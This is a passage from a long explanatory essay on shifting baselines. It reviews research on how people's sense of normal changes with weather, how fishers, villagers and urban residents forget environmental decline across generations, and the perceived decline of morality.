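The constant C stands for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is in itself. Once people's sense of normal matches actual conditions, the second term is zero and only C remains. C is small for an exam mark, which matters mostly by comparison, but it may be large and negative for a bitterly cold week. The two Twitter results are consistent if remarks depend mainly on the gap between actual conditions and what seems normal, while mood depends largely on C.

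Frederick and Loewenstein also distinguish a shift in the neutral point from desensitisation, a general numbing. They imagine a prisoner in a seven-foot cell who is at first so wretched that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. If his neutral point shifts, seven feet comes to feel ordinary and he wants the extra two feet very much. If he becomes desensitised, he stops caring about either cell. Similarly, an angler whose neutral point has shifted to a poor river would still resent a worse one, but would not miss the river of fifty years ago.

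The weather tweets seem to reflect a shift in what temperatures people consider normal more than a general numbing to temperature. In counties where recent years had been warmer than the 1980s, people commented less on warmth and more on cold, and where recent years had been cooler, they did the reverse. General numbing would have reduced both kinds of comment.

Later research suggests that the hedonic treadmill theory is too simple. Studies in the 2000s followed the same people for years and measured their satisfaction before and after events such as widowhood, divorce and unemployment. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, these studies undermined the belief that people adapt to anything, and psychologists now widely accept that well-being can change permanently, although most people's stays fairly stable. Some experiences even get worse with repetition. Frederick and Loewenstein give the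 example of a disliked roommate, who becomes more irritating each month.

How much heat harms people's mood seems to depend partly on income. Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal impacts of rising temperatures on global human sentiment*, analysed 1.2 billion social media posts from 157 countries. Above 35 °C, the posts became about 25 per cent more negative in lower-income countries and 8 per cent in better-off ones, according to MIT's *Study links rising temperatures and declining moods*. Many of the poorer countries are hot, so familiarity with such days has evidently not made them harmless. Wang and colleagues project that even if rising incomes help people to cope, average sentiment will be 2.3 per cent lower in 2100 than in 2019.

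### Warming to 2100 as people would feel it

Moore and colleagues then applied their formula to the rest of the century. They took 40 runs of a climate model for the contiguous United States under RCP 8.5, a scenario of very high emissions, and compared each year's temperature with the fixed average of 1981–2010 and with the moving standard. The departures from the fixed average grew very large, while those from the moving standard stayed slightly above zero throughout. Despite the rapid warming, 26 per cent of years, on average across the runs, were cooler than people would expect.

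The invented example above gave a similar figure, 27 per cent. The close agreement is partly luck, since it depends on the variation chosen, but with any window of a few years, many years will feel cool.

Climate Central's *How was this winter's cold perceived* (2019) made a similar calculation for a single winter. The winter was warmer than the 1880–1929 average but often colder than the winters of 2011–2017. In 159 of 239 places, residents who judged by recent years would have counted more cold weeks than the long record showed. Climate Central calculated these perceptions from the 2019 study's findings and did not survey residents.

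The projection to 2100 is also a calculation, and it assumes that people will keep updating their sense of normal as they did in 2014–2016, when temperatures were far below those at the end of the scenario. Moore and colleagues warn that the body may react differently to heat beyond the range of their data, and that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and fires than to a change in average temperature.

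It is also unclear how much perceived weather affects what people believe. Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change across counties was related to recent departures from the moving standard, even after they allowed for warming since the 1980s, but they present this as a preliminary result. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) later used the weights from the Twitter study in a model of climate and society. In runs with a fixed standard, everyone ends up in favour of climate policy, but with a moving standard, opponents who give extra weight to evidence on their side take the cool-feeling years as confirmation and keep their views. When the researchers fitted the model to opinion polls from nine wealthy countries, however, perceived weather played a fairly small part in forming opinion. A standard that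 moves quickly may therefore do less political harm than the projection suggests.

### How long the window is

Nobody seems to have repeated the Twitter analysis with a longer run of posts, but two studies from China point to much longer windows. In *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared written records of drought and flood in the Yellow River basin between 1470 and 1900 with a tree-ring record of wet and dry years. If chroniclers judged each year against recent experience, their descriptions should match the tree rings better when each year's tree-ring value is also measured against the years just before it. Of the window lengths tested, 20 to 40 years usually gave the best match within spans of two centuries, and the best windows averaged 33 years.

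A 33-year average has a lag of 17 years, so warming of 0.05 °C a year would feel like 0.85 °C, about four times as much as with a four-year lag. But the Chinese evidence is weak. Agreement between the two records was 0.19 before any adjustment, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best window improved the match by about 20 per cent on average within the two-century spans, but by only 5 per cent over the whole period, where the best window was about 18 years. Tree rings are also an imperfect measure of rainfall. Song and colleagues also simulated chroniclers, and those who judged by their own lives produced a best window of about a generation. The simulation shows that lived experience could create the pattern, but other causes could have done so too.

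The other study, *Adaptation cannot keep pace with projected temperature increase* (Chen, Tan-Soo and Ye, 2023), used surveys of the same Chinese people's well-being in 2010, 2014 and 2018. The researchers chose people who had lived in one place since birth, and compared the temperature in the 30 days before each interview with the average for the same 30 days in every year of that person's life. Each degree above this personal average lowered well-being by 0.023 points on a five-point scale, a small effect of about 2 per cent of a standard deviation. It came mainly from weather hotter than the person was used to. When they used the average of only the previous two to ten years instead, they found no significant effect.

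The studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the two-to-eight-year window. People may stop remarking on heat within a few years, while their bodies, houses and habits take decades to adjust. That would also fit the tweets, which showed no recovery in mood over the period studied. The lack of a significant effect also does not prove that short windows are irrelevant to well-being, since an effect this small is easy to miss.

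Chen and colleagues' projections follow the rule that the felt departure from normal equals the yearly change in temperature times the number of years by which people's sense of normal lags behind. If the world reaches net-zero emissions and warming levels off, people's sense of normal catches up and the harm to well-being disappears by about 2080. With higher emissions, the temperature keeps rising faster than people adjust, and the harm persists.

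News can lead people to judge the present against a longer past. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* reports a survey in which 1,605 Americans compared the heat of 2022 with that of earlier years. People in places with more record-breaking days rated the daytime heat as more excessive, but ten extra record days raised the rating by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. These people were not significantly more likely to believe in climate change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Experiencing record-breaking heat days affects perception of weather trends* notes that people cannot tell that a day has broken a record by stepping outside. They learn it from the news, which in this case compared the day with 72 years of measurements.

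Some memories also continue to affect a person's standard long after the experience. Frederick and Loewenstein cite a finding by the psychologist Allen Parducci, who read the memoirs of Russians who lost their wealth when they fled the 1917 revolution. These Russians seem to have felt poor for the rest of their lives because they kept comparing what they had with the fortunes of their youth. If their standard had been a weighted average of their past experience, it would have fallen within a few years. Their loss was large, sudden and personal, and they had no trouble remembering it.

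## What is forgotten within a lifetime and between generations

Most people who live beside a shrinking wood or fishery remember its earlier state far less vividly than the Russian exiles remembered their fortunes, and newcomers have no memory of it. Their standard can fall because they no longer know, or never knew, what the place used to be like, regardless of how they would have felt about the loss had they known of it. Researchers have looked for this forgetting among fishers, hunters, villagers and city dwellers. Asking people about the past is fairly easy, but it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer comes from forgetting or from some other kind of error.

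### Four kinds of mistake

In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009) set out a way to distinguish forgetting within a lifetime from forgetting between generations. A researcher has to find out whether the environment changed, whether people's reports differ with age or experience, and whether those reports match independent records.

| What the records show | What villagers say | Term |
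|---|---|---|
| A fall from 100 pairs to 30 | Older people remember about 100 pairs, while younger people think 30 is the usual number | Generational amnesia |
| A fall from 100 pairs to 30 | A lifelong resident says there have always been about 30 | Personal amnesia |
| A fall from 100 pairs to 30 | A lifelong resident says there are still about 100 | Change blindness |
| About 30 pairs throughout | A lifelong resident remembers 100 | Memory illusion |

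If a researcher asks only whether the number of sparrows has changed, the resident with personal amnesia and the one with change blindness will both say no. The first has forgotten how many sparrows there used to be, while the second hasn't noticed how many there are now. The researcher can tell them apart by asking about each date separately and checking the answers against the counts. Old records would correct the first resident's mistake, and looking at the sparrows there now would correct the second's.

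Generational amnesia and memory illusion are just as easy to confuse. In both cases, an old villager may report 100 pairs and a young one 30, and only the records show which of them is right. Papworth and colleagues therefore set two conditions for identifying shifting baseline syndrome. The environment must have changed, and the changes people perceive must agree with the biological data. If both hold, a difference between age groups points to generational amnesia, and a belief that present conditions also held in the past points to personal amnesia.

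Later writers have been less strict. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* defines personal amnesia broadly enough to include change blindness and memory illusion. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, keep the four terms separate but put all of them under the syndrome. On that usage, an older person who remembers a decline that never happened would be evidence for the syndrome, as would a younger person who has never heard of a real one.

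### What turnover does without any forgetting

Pauly's argument needs no failure of memory, only the replacement of one generation by the next. If a fish stock shrinks by 2 per cent a year, someone with k years' experience has seen this share of it disappear:

loss seen = 1 − 0.98ᵏ

A fisher who has worked for 20 years has seen the stock fall by 33 per cent, and one who has worked for 40 years has seen it fall by 55 per cent. Over a century the stock loses 87 per cent. Because it shrinks by the same percentage every year, a fisher with 20 years' experience will report that a third of the fish have gone, whether he is speaking early in the decline or near its end. As long as the port keeps the same mix of experienced fishers and beginners, they will keep reporting the same moderate loss while the stock approaches zero.

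Talk between generations changes this, but it has to be persuasive. Suppose that a new group of fishers arrives every 20 years and learns from the group before. Each newcomer places his baseline at a date somewhere between the one his elders use and the day he started, giving the elders' date a weight f. If his baseline lies T years before his arrival, and the elders' baseline lies T + 20 years before it, then once the pattern has settled

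T = f × (T + 20), which gives T = 20 × f / (1 − f)

A newcomer who gives the elders' date half the weight has a baseline 20 years older than his career, which adds only one generation to the collective memory. He starts work believing that a third of the fish have already gone. If he gives their date 80 per cent of the weight, his baseline is 80 years older than his career, and he knows when he starts that four fifths of the fish have gone.

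Age differences in reported losses are harder to interpret because older fishers have watched for longer. They would report greater losses than younger fishers even if everyone had a perfect memory and they never talked to each other. "Amnesia" is a misleading word for the younger fishers' position, since they never knew the earlier conditions and so can't have forgotten them.

### Forgetting what one has seen

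Generational turnover cannot explain why someone would lose track of a change she lived through. To look for this kind of forgetting, Papworth and colleagues asked 50 villagers in Yorkshire, England, to name the three most common birds at present and at an earlier date. Eighteen of them (36%) named the same three birds for both.

Naming the same three species as the most common at both dates looks like personal amnesia, but there are two other possible explanations. Those species may have been the most common in that villager's garden both times, so the answer was right. Or the villager may not have known what was common at the earlier date and guessed by repeating the present list, which is ignorance of the past more than a belief that nothing has changed. The bird records used for comparison were too weak to settle the matter. The study shows how to test for personal amnesia but doesn't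 establish how common it is.

A larger British survey found little evidence that people forget changes within their own lifetimes. For *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey, Papworth and colleagues surveyed 330 people online about ten bird species, including the swallow, the house sparrow and the cuckoo. Participants ranked the birds they recognised from most to least abundant, both for the present and for when they were 18. The researchers compared each ranking with national bird counts that go back to 1966. According to Anthropocene's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020), only a few participants described the present well but recalled no change since they were 18.

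Age made a clearer difference. People of all ages were about equally accurate about the present, but older people's rankings for when they were 18 agreed better with the bird counts. Jones and colleagues call this generational amnesia. It is a strange example, however, because the survey asked everyone about a time they had lived through. A 25-year-old had to think back seven years and a 65-year-old 47, yet younger participants still did worse. They lacked knowledge of birds in their own recent past, so the gap did not come from older people failing to pass knowledge on.

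The number of species that people could recognise by sight was more closely associated with how well they knew the trends than their age was, which also supports that reading. Older participants may have paid more attention to birds when they were 18, or have learnt about them later from books. Rankings are also an imprecise measure, because a species can lose half its numbers and keep its place if the species ranked near it decline too.

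The study did show that the difference could matter for conservation. Older people were more likely than younger ones to see a need for action on three declining species: the house sparrow, the cuckoo and the tree pipit.

### What old fishers know and young ones do not

Fishing communities have given the clearest evidence of forgetting between generations. In 2005, when nobody had yet quantified Pauly's idea, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues surveyed 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish had declined steeply over the previous 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many species that had become scarce as young fishers did, and four times as many exhausted fishing grounds. On their best days, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Most of the young fishers did not realise that big fish used to be common,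 or that people had once made good catches close to the shore.

Papworth and colleagues' objection follows from their second condition. The study used the fishers' accounts as evidence of both the decline and what people believed about it, with no separate record to check them against. It would have found the same gap if the old men had exaggerated.

The three results also differ in their value as evidence. Generational turnover alone would produce the counts of depleted species and sites, because a man who started fishing in 1995 cannot have watched a bay empty in the 1970s. The best-day catches are biased because a longer career offers more chances of an exceptional day, but this bias is probably small. If daily catches follow an exponential distribution, with many poor days and a few very good ones, the best catch in 50 years should be only about a fifth larger than the best in ten. Career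 length falls far short of explaining the 25-fold difference in grouper catches, so they are good evidence that the sea had changed. The young fishers' ignorance of the earlier abundance bears most directly on Pauly's claim, because they could have learnt about it from older men working in the same ports.

A comparison between generations is fairer when everyone judges change from the same date. In interviews for *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, older fishers tended to report a greater relative decrease since 1970 than younger ones did. Both groups were judging the same period, so the difference comes from what the younger fishers had or had not heard about the years before they started fishing, not from older fishers describing a longer period.

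*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* (Bender, Machado and colleagues, 2014) supplies some of the missing records. It draws on interviews with 214 fishers in Arraial do Cabo, a fishing town in the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro. Line fishers with more than 30 years' experience named an average of 10.5 overexploited species, those with 16 to 30 years named 5.5, and those with less than 16 years named 2.0. The same groups named an average of 11.3, 4.5 and 2.0 depleted sites. Fishers who worked with beach nets or spears showed the same pattern.

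The researchers compared these answers with two kinds of data. Daily landing records from 1992 to 2008 showed falling catches of bluefish per hour of fishing. Divers who counted reef fish between 1992 and 2012 found fewer groupers from 1997 onwards, and after 1995 they no longer recorded a large species of parrotfish found only in Brazil. The old fishers were right that these fish had declined. But line fishers remembered good bluefish catches of about 1,200 kilograms in the 1960s, compared with 370 now, and the landing records start some thirty years too late to check the 1960s figure, so they cannot confirm the full size of the decline.

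The beginners had noticed the decline too. About 83 per cent of all the fishers interviewed recognised that the fish they caught had become scarcer. The generations differed mostly in how much they thought had been lost, and from where.

### Forgotten animals of the Yangtze

Extinction is a clearer test than decline because nobody can dispute that it happened and newcomers cannot encounter the animal. In 2008 the conservation scientist Samuel Turvey returned to China's Yangtze River, where an expedition two years earlier had failed to find any baiji, the river's dolphin. *Rapidly shifting baselines in Yangtze fishing communities* (Turvey, Barrett and colleagues, 2010) reports the survey that followed.

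The team interviewed 599 people aged 22 to 90 about the baiji and the Chinese paddlefish. The paddlefish could grow to seven metres and had been an important catch until the 1980s. Mongabay (2020) reports a later analysis, which estimates that the paddlefish became functionally extinct in 1993, meaning too few were left for the species to recover, and disappeared completely by 2010. By that estimate, fishers who began work after 1996 started when the paddlefish was already functionally extinct.

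Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten* (2010) reports that 89.7 per cent of interviewees had heard of the baiji and 66.2 per cent had heard of the paddlefish. Among those who had started fishing after 1996, more than 70 per cent had never heard of the paddlefish and 23 per cent had never heard of the baiji. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the question, because the interviewers showed them photographs, used the local names and described the animals. Turvey recalled old men explaining how to catch a paddlefish on a long line while a fisherman of 30 or 40, sitting a couple of metres away, had no idea what they were talking about.

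The Yangtze study is the best evidence that a community can lose knowledge within about a decade, while people who hold it are still alive and willing to talk. The old fishers had not forgotten, so personal amnesia played no part. The finding also doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of past animal numbers. But the study measured whether people had heard of two species, not what they thought a normal river should contain. A young fisher who has never heard of the paddlefish might still know that the Yangtze once held far more fish.

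People who began fishing after 1996 were about three times as likely to be unaware of the paddlefish as of the baiji. The baiji featured in myths along the river, and conservationists had campaigned for it, whereas hardly anyone had campaigned for the paddlefish. Stories and publicity seem to have kept people aware of the baiji after they stopped encountering it, although the two animals also differed in how long they survived.

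Turvey concluded that if communities forget vanished animals so quickly, a fisher who describes one to biologists searching for lost species may have seen it recently.

### Counting the studies

For their 2024 systematic review, Soga and Gaston looked for studies that had measured whether people's environmental baselines differ with age or experience. Their first search found 843 papers. After a further search and a reading of the likely candidates, they had 73 studies from 30 countries, containing 77 separate measures of perception. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of these measures and younger people in nine. Results for the other 13 were unclear or conflicting.

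| Subject | Measures | Older people higher | Unclear | Younger people higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 |
| Depletion of natural resources, mainly fish | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of biodiversity | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 |

If age made no difference, the 64 clear results should split about evenly, and a split of 55 to nine would be extraordinarily unlikely. The pattern also held in both rich and poor countries and on every continent with more than a couple of measures.

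The difference between older and younger people's baselines was much stronger for fish than for the climate. Older people held the higher baseline in 96 per cent of the clear results on natural resources, compared with 77 per cent for climate change. Including the unclear results lowers the climate figure to 24 out of 42, a little over half. Soga and Gaston suggest that fish may have declined more than the climate has changed in the places studied, and that poor farmers of every age watch the weather closely because their crops depend on it. Only 12 measures covered anything other than climate or natural resources, too few for a firm conclusion about wildlife or pollution.

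Soga and Gaston used vote counting, a crude method, because the studies had asked such different questions that they could not average the results. They recorded only the direction of each study's result, so a tiny difference that could easily be chance counted as much as a large and certain one, and a survey of a few dozen people counted as much as one of thousands. Where a study reported several outcomes for one measure, more than 70 per cent of them had to point the same way for the result to count as clear. The tally shows how consistent the direction is but does not measure how far baselines have moved, which varies widely between studies. In one study from Alaska, the share of people who thought that their water had got worse was over 70 per cent lower in the younger generations than in the older ones, while a few other studies found almost no difference.

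The studies were of moderate quality at best, scoring an average of 2.0 on a scale that runs to five. Only half controlled for any other factor, such as gender, that might explain a difference between age groups, and none checked whether people who refused to take part differed from those who agreed. Farmers, fishers and others who live off the land or sea supplied 60 of the 77 measures. These people have unusual reasons to notice change, so the results may not apply to office workers or ministers.

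Soga and Gaston also suspect publication bias, above all in fisheries. Fisheries researchers often set out to find a difference between generations, and those who found none may not have published. This could well have inflated the 22 to one split in that field. It is less likely to have produced the overall split of 55 to nine, which would become statistically indistinguishable from an even split only if about 27 unpublished measures favoured younger people.

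A flaw that biases every study in the same direction would be more serious, because adding more studies cannot remove it. Many of the surveys asked how much people thought the environment had changed, not what they regarded as normal. Soga and Gaston accept that the first question is a more indirect measure of a baseline. When people answer it about their own lifetimes, older people have a longer period to describe, so they will report more change even if everyone's knowledge is perfect, as the turnover example shows. This probably affected some of the 55 results.

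Most of the studies also lacked detailed records of the past environment, so they fail Papworth's second condition. Without such records, older people could be remembering declines that never happened. Soga and Gaston think such false memories cannot explain much, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. Older people were therefore right about the direction of change, though they may have overstated its size.

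In *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013) reviewed 84 studies that compared what people of different ages knew about plants, such as medicinal plants and wild foods. They found evidence of the syndrome in 54 per cent. They counted a study as evidence if younger people knew less and a resident or researcher mentioned, often only in passing, that plants were disappearing. They also warn that learning takes time. A woman of 60 may know more plants than her granddaughter because she has had forty more years to learn them, and the granddaughter may know just as many when she is 60.

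### What one survey cannot show

Soga and Gaston found no study that had tracked people's baselines over time. All 73 studies they reviewed compared people of different ages at a single date. In such a survey, everyone aged 60 was born in the same year, so any difference between them and 40-year-olds could come from being older or from having been born earlier. No statistical adjustment can separate the two.

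Suppose that in 2000 a port's 60-year-old fishers say a normal catch on a good day is 100 kilograms, while its 40-year-olds say 60 kilograms. If people keep the baseline they formed when they started fishing, the younger group will still say 60 kilograms when they turn 60 in 2020, and the port's standard will have fallen, as Pauly described. But people may instead raise their estimates as they age, perhaps because they hear more stories or grow fonder of the past. In that case, the younger group will say 100 kilograms in 2020, as their elders did, and the port's standard will not have changed. The 2000 survey is consistent with both explanations, so researchers would need to survey the port again to tell which is right.

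Age groups may also perceive decline differently for reasons that have little to do with what they know. *Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas*, a 2026 paper on Brazil, points out that a perception is a judgement. Two fishers with identical knowledge of the catch may describe its decline differently because one depends on it for his income and the other is about to retire.

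A small survey of mostly middle-aged people may miss a real age difference. For a doctoral thesis, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Jones (2021) repeated the bird survey in Finland and examined the effect of sampling only part of the range of ages or experience. A narrow range weakens the statistical relationship between age and experience of change, even when that relationship is strong in the whole population. In some of Jones's comparisons, a restricted sample had to be up to 45 per cent larger to have the same chance of detecting the relationship. Jones also found no significant effect of experience among managers of British bird and nature reserves. In that case, the calculations suggested that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much.

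### Newcomers of every age

Older people in a fishing village are usually also more experienced, so it is hard to separate the effects of age and experience in a survey there. This is easier in a new town, where a 70-year-old may have arrived last year. Gao and colleagues therefore studied Qunli New Town, a district of Harbin in north-eastern China. Until the 2000s it was mostly rural, with farmland, fishponds and a large marsh. Developers then cleared the land, and the authorities later restored wetlands and cleaned up the river. According to official records, the number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020.

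Gao interviewed 42 people in the town, and the team then analysed 1,018 responses to an online questionnaire. Fourteen of its questions tested what people knew about the area before and after the development, and the researchers marked the answers against official records. In the team's model, people who had known the place ten years longer gave about 19 per cent more correct answers overall, and 27 per cent more on the questions about the earlier landscape. Age made no significant difference once the researchers had allowed for how long people had known the place. People who had more education, were more interested in nature or made longer visits to the parks also knew more, while those who got their information from state television knew less about the past.

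This result is important for the theory, although it comes from one town and relies on official figures. It suggests that effects earlier studies attributed to generational differences may often be due to how long people have known a place. If so, a baseline can shift without anyone dying or retiring, wherever enough residents move away and newcomers replace them.

The survey also gives rare examples of the separate mistakes in Papworth's scheme. Former residents of the old town and people who had visited it often knew less than others about the state of the new one. Some had stopped going once the farmland, the factories and their friends had gone. An 88-year-old engineer who used to work at a pumping plant there saw no reason to return. Such people risk remembering the past well but having an outdated picture of the present, a kind of change blindness caused by absence. A 55-year-old man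 made a different error when he asserted that the site had no nature or inhabitants before the planners arrived.

Most respondents nevertheless judged correctly how green space, water quality and the number of fish species had changed. Those who were wrong tended to say that conditions had improved. Gao and colleagues class this mistake as personal amnesia in people who had known the area before 2009, when the recovery began. It fits Papworth's definition poorly, because these people did not believe that present conditions had always held. They seem to have noticed the recovery but forgotten the earlier decline. The original scheme did not allow for this mistake because it assumed a single downward trend.

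### Where the generations agree

Two other recent studies found only some of the differences between generations that they looked for. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) studied two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil, one beside a badly damaged forest and the other beside a guarded one. They note that earlier research, including Papworth's work with hunters in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, had often found that younger people underestimated how far resources had declined. They expected to find the same in Brazil, with a wider gap between generations beside the damaged forest.

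About 200 residents of two communities judged whether each of ten medicinal tree species had become more common, had become less common or had not changed since their childhood or their first contact with it. Their answers did not differ significantly between age groups in either community. Older people tended to list more medicinal species when asked which ones they knew, but the condition of the forest did not clearly affect this gap.

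The researchers credit the agreement to elders who pass on what they know. They may be right, and they did find that residents of both communities taught one another about the plants, but their description of the place suggests a simpler explanation. The ten trees often grow in small orchards on people's land, so they may have stayed within easy reach while the forest around them shrank. If so, Papworth's first condition was not met, because there was little change in these trees to notice. The team had satellite data on forest loss but no counts of the trees. They describe the work as exploratory, and with only one community of each kind, they could not have separated the effect of the forest from other differences between the two places.

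A study of fireflies in Morelia, a Mexican city that covered 15 times as much land in 2020 as in 1960, had similarly mixed results. For *Oral history as a citizen science tool to understand biodiversity loss*, Rivera Ramírez, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) questioned 112 residents aged five and over. The three generations did not differ significantly in how they thought firefly numbers had changed, but they did differ in what they said about the places where they had seen fireflies. Among people over 20, 85 per cent said that those places had changed, usually through building or the loss of green space. Only 16 people had noticed no change, and half of them were in the youngest group.

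Both findings are fragile. Only 72 people had seen fireflies in the city and could answer most of these questions. That leaves about two dozen in each generation, and comparing such small groups could easily miss a moderate difference. The city also has no long-term counts of fireflies, so nobody can check what older people recalled about numbers. Surveys do confirm that fireflies have disappeared from some of the sites they remembered, so those memories were right about where the insects used to live.

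About two thirds of those asked said they had told family or friends about the fireflies they had seen. Yet only 17 per cent of participants had ever heard such a story, and all of them were over 20. Perhaps people mostly tell these stories to others their own age, who also remember fireflies. Or perhaps they do tell children, but a child who has never seen a field full of fireflies has no similar experience to relate the story to.

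## When people perceive a decline that did not happen

Older people who say that fish or birds have declined are usually right about the direction. But people also report declines where the evidence shows little or none. The largest body of data on this concerns moral behaviour. Most people in dozens of countries think that morality is declining, whereas people who were simply blind to decline would think their neighbours about as honest as ever.

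### Seventy years of moral decline

In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had put to about 221,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined. The share who said so did not depend significantly on the year of the poll. In polls from 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007, a majority reported decline on 86 per cent of the questions.

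The answers reflected more than general pessimism. People reported more decline over longer periods than over shorter ones, which fits a belief in steady decline. They also made exceptions, and 59 per cent said that the treatment of African Americans had improved.

In a new survey, Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.9 for 2000, 4.8 for 2010 and 4.4 for 2020. In another, older participants reported more decline since their birth than younger ones did, but only because they had lived longer. The decline they reported per year of life was the same at every age. So an age gap like the one in fishing communities can appear even where there may have been no loss.

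Mastroianni and Gilbert checked whether behaviour had really got worse by examining survey questions about the present alone, such as whether people mostly try to be helpful. They found 107 that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart between 1965 and 2020, with 4.5 million respondents. If morality had been falling for decades, the answers should have worsened. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers.

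A shifting baseline could produce the same stability if people had grown used to worse behaviour and now called it "helpful". Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of the questions concerned specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, whose meaning does not change from one decade to the next. They also cite a laboratory game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Cooperation rose between 1956 and 2017, yet most people believe it fell. The game is artificial, but researchers counted the players' choices, so the evidence does not depend on anyone's standard of good behaviour.

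### How memory could create a decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases together make people perceive a decline. People hear more about strangers behaving badly than about strangers behaving well, which makes the present look bad. Bad events also fade from memory faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was.

Suppose that every year a woman hears of 60 unkind acts and 40 kind ones. Ten years after a given year, she has forgotten half of its unkind acts but only a fifth of its kind ones, so she remembers 30 unkind acts and 32 kind ones. Kind acts make up 52 per cent of what she remembers from that year but 40 per cent of what she hears now, so people seem to have become less kind, although they have not changed.

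The illusion should weaken for people she knows well, about whom she hears mostly good things. With 80 kind acts and 20 unkind ones, the same forgetting creates a gap of about 6 percentage points instead of 12. When Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 283 people to compare 2005 with 2020, participants thought people in general had become worse by 0.36 points on the scale, but that the individuals they had known throughout had improved by 0.23 points. Forgetting alone shrinks the gap but does not reverse it, so something else probably contributes, perhaps growing affection.

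The illusion should also disappear for years that people cannot remember. Another 387 participants rated people in 2021 at 4.27, people when the participants were about 20 at 4.96, and people around the time of the participants' birth at 5.13. The ratings for 20 and 40 years before their birth were 5.14 and 5.05, which did not differ significantly. So participants placed the start of the decline around their birth. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) repeated this study with 533 people and found the same pattern.

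The replication firmly establishes that people believe in a decline, but the explanation for that belief is less certain. Nobody remembers the year of their birth, so biased memory cannot directly explain why participants rated that year higher than the year they turned 20. Participants may have extended the decline they believed in back to the start of their lives, then repeated their last answer for years they knew nothing about. Mastroianni and Gilbert say only that the two biases they propose are a plausible cause.

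*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?*, a 2022 study, found evidence of a different memory bias, in which people project their own present traits onto the children of the past. Well-read adults imagine that children used to read more, while narcissistic adults are less likely than others to think that children have become more narcissistic.

### Whether anything really declined

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* that the polls cannot support a claim about seventy years. Most of the questions about current behaviour cover roughly 2000 to 2015, and only four go back to the 1960s or 1970s. One of those is whether people are afraid to walk alone near their home at night. About the same share said yes in the 1960s as now, although the violent crime rate is now about two and a half times higher. Alexander suggests that people felt as safe as before because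 many had moved to safer suburbs. He also notes that violent crime has fallen since 1990, so the trend depends on the starting date.

His most telling example is trust. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from about 45 to 30 per cent in fifty years, yet Mastroianni and Gilbert's method classes the change as negligible. Arithmetic explains why. For a yes-or-no question, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), where p is the share saying yes. With p averaging 0.375, that is about 0.234. A steady fall of 0.15 has a variance of 0.15²/12, or about 0.0019, so

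share of variation explained by the year = 0.0019 / 0.234 ≈ 0.8%

Most of the variation is between people in the same year, so even a large change in the average explains little of it. By the same calculation, if the year explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers to a question, which is the reported average, those answers could have shifted by about nine percentage points in either direction. The polls therefore rule out a collapse in everyday decency but leave room for a modest decline. A reply in the comments at Experimental History, Mastroianni's own blog, says that the early trust surveys were too erratic to establish a large fall, and estimates any real fall at a few points.

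Other measures did fall. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* reports that Chinese students' empathy scores fell between 2009 and 2019, and cites a similar drop among American students between 1979 and 2009. It is also uncertain whether the belief in decline has stayed constant. Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) points out that the 177 poll results come from more than 70 differently worded questions, which could obscure a trend. Answers to one question that pollsters often repeated, about satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics, became clearly more negative.

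Alexander's own explanation is that people take their moral baseline from their youth, and later generations stop trying to meet it. Someone raised in 1940 to value chastity and churchgoing would see a real decline by 2020, measured against the rules of 1940. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares ratings from 2000–2003 with recent ones in 22 societies and gives this explanation some support. But if people judged every period by the rules of their childhood, they should also rate the decades before their birth as worse. Neither the original study nor the replication found a significant difference. The explanation also works better for chastity than for kindness, which people of all ages claim to value.

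### When a problem shrinks and the category grows

Even a real improvement can escape notice if people become stricter as it happens. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. In follow-up experiments, the same shift occurred even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for following that instruction.

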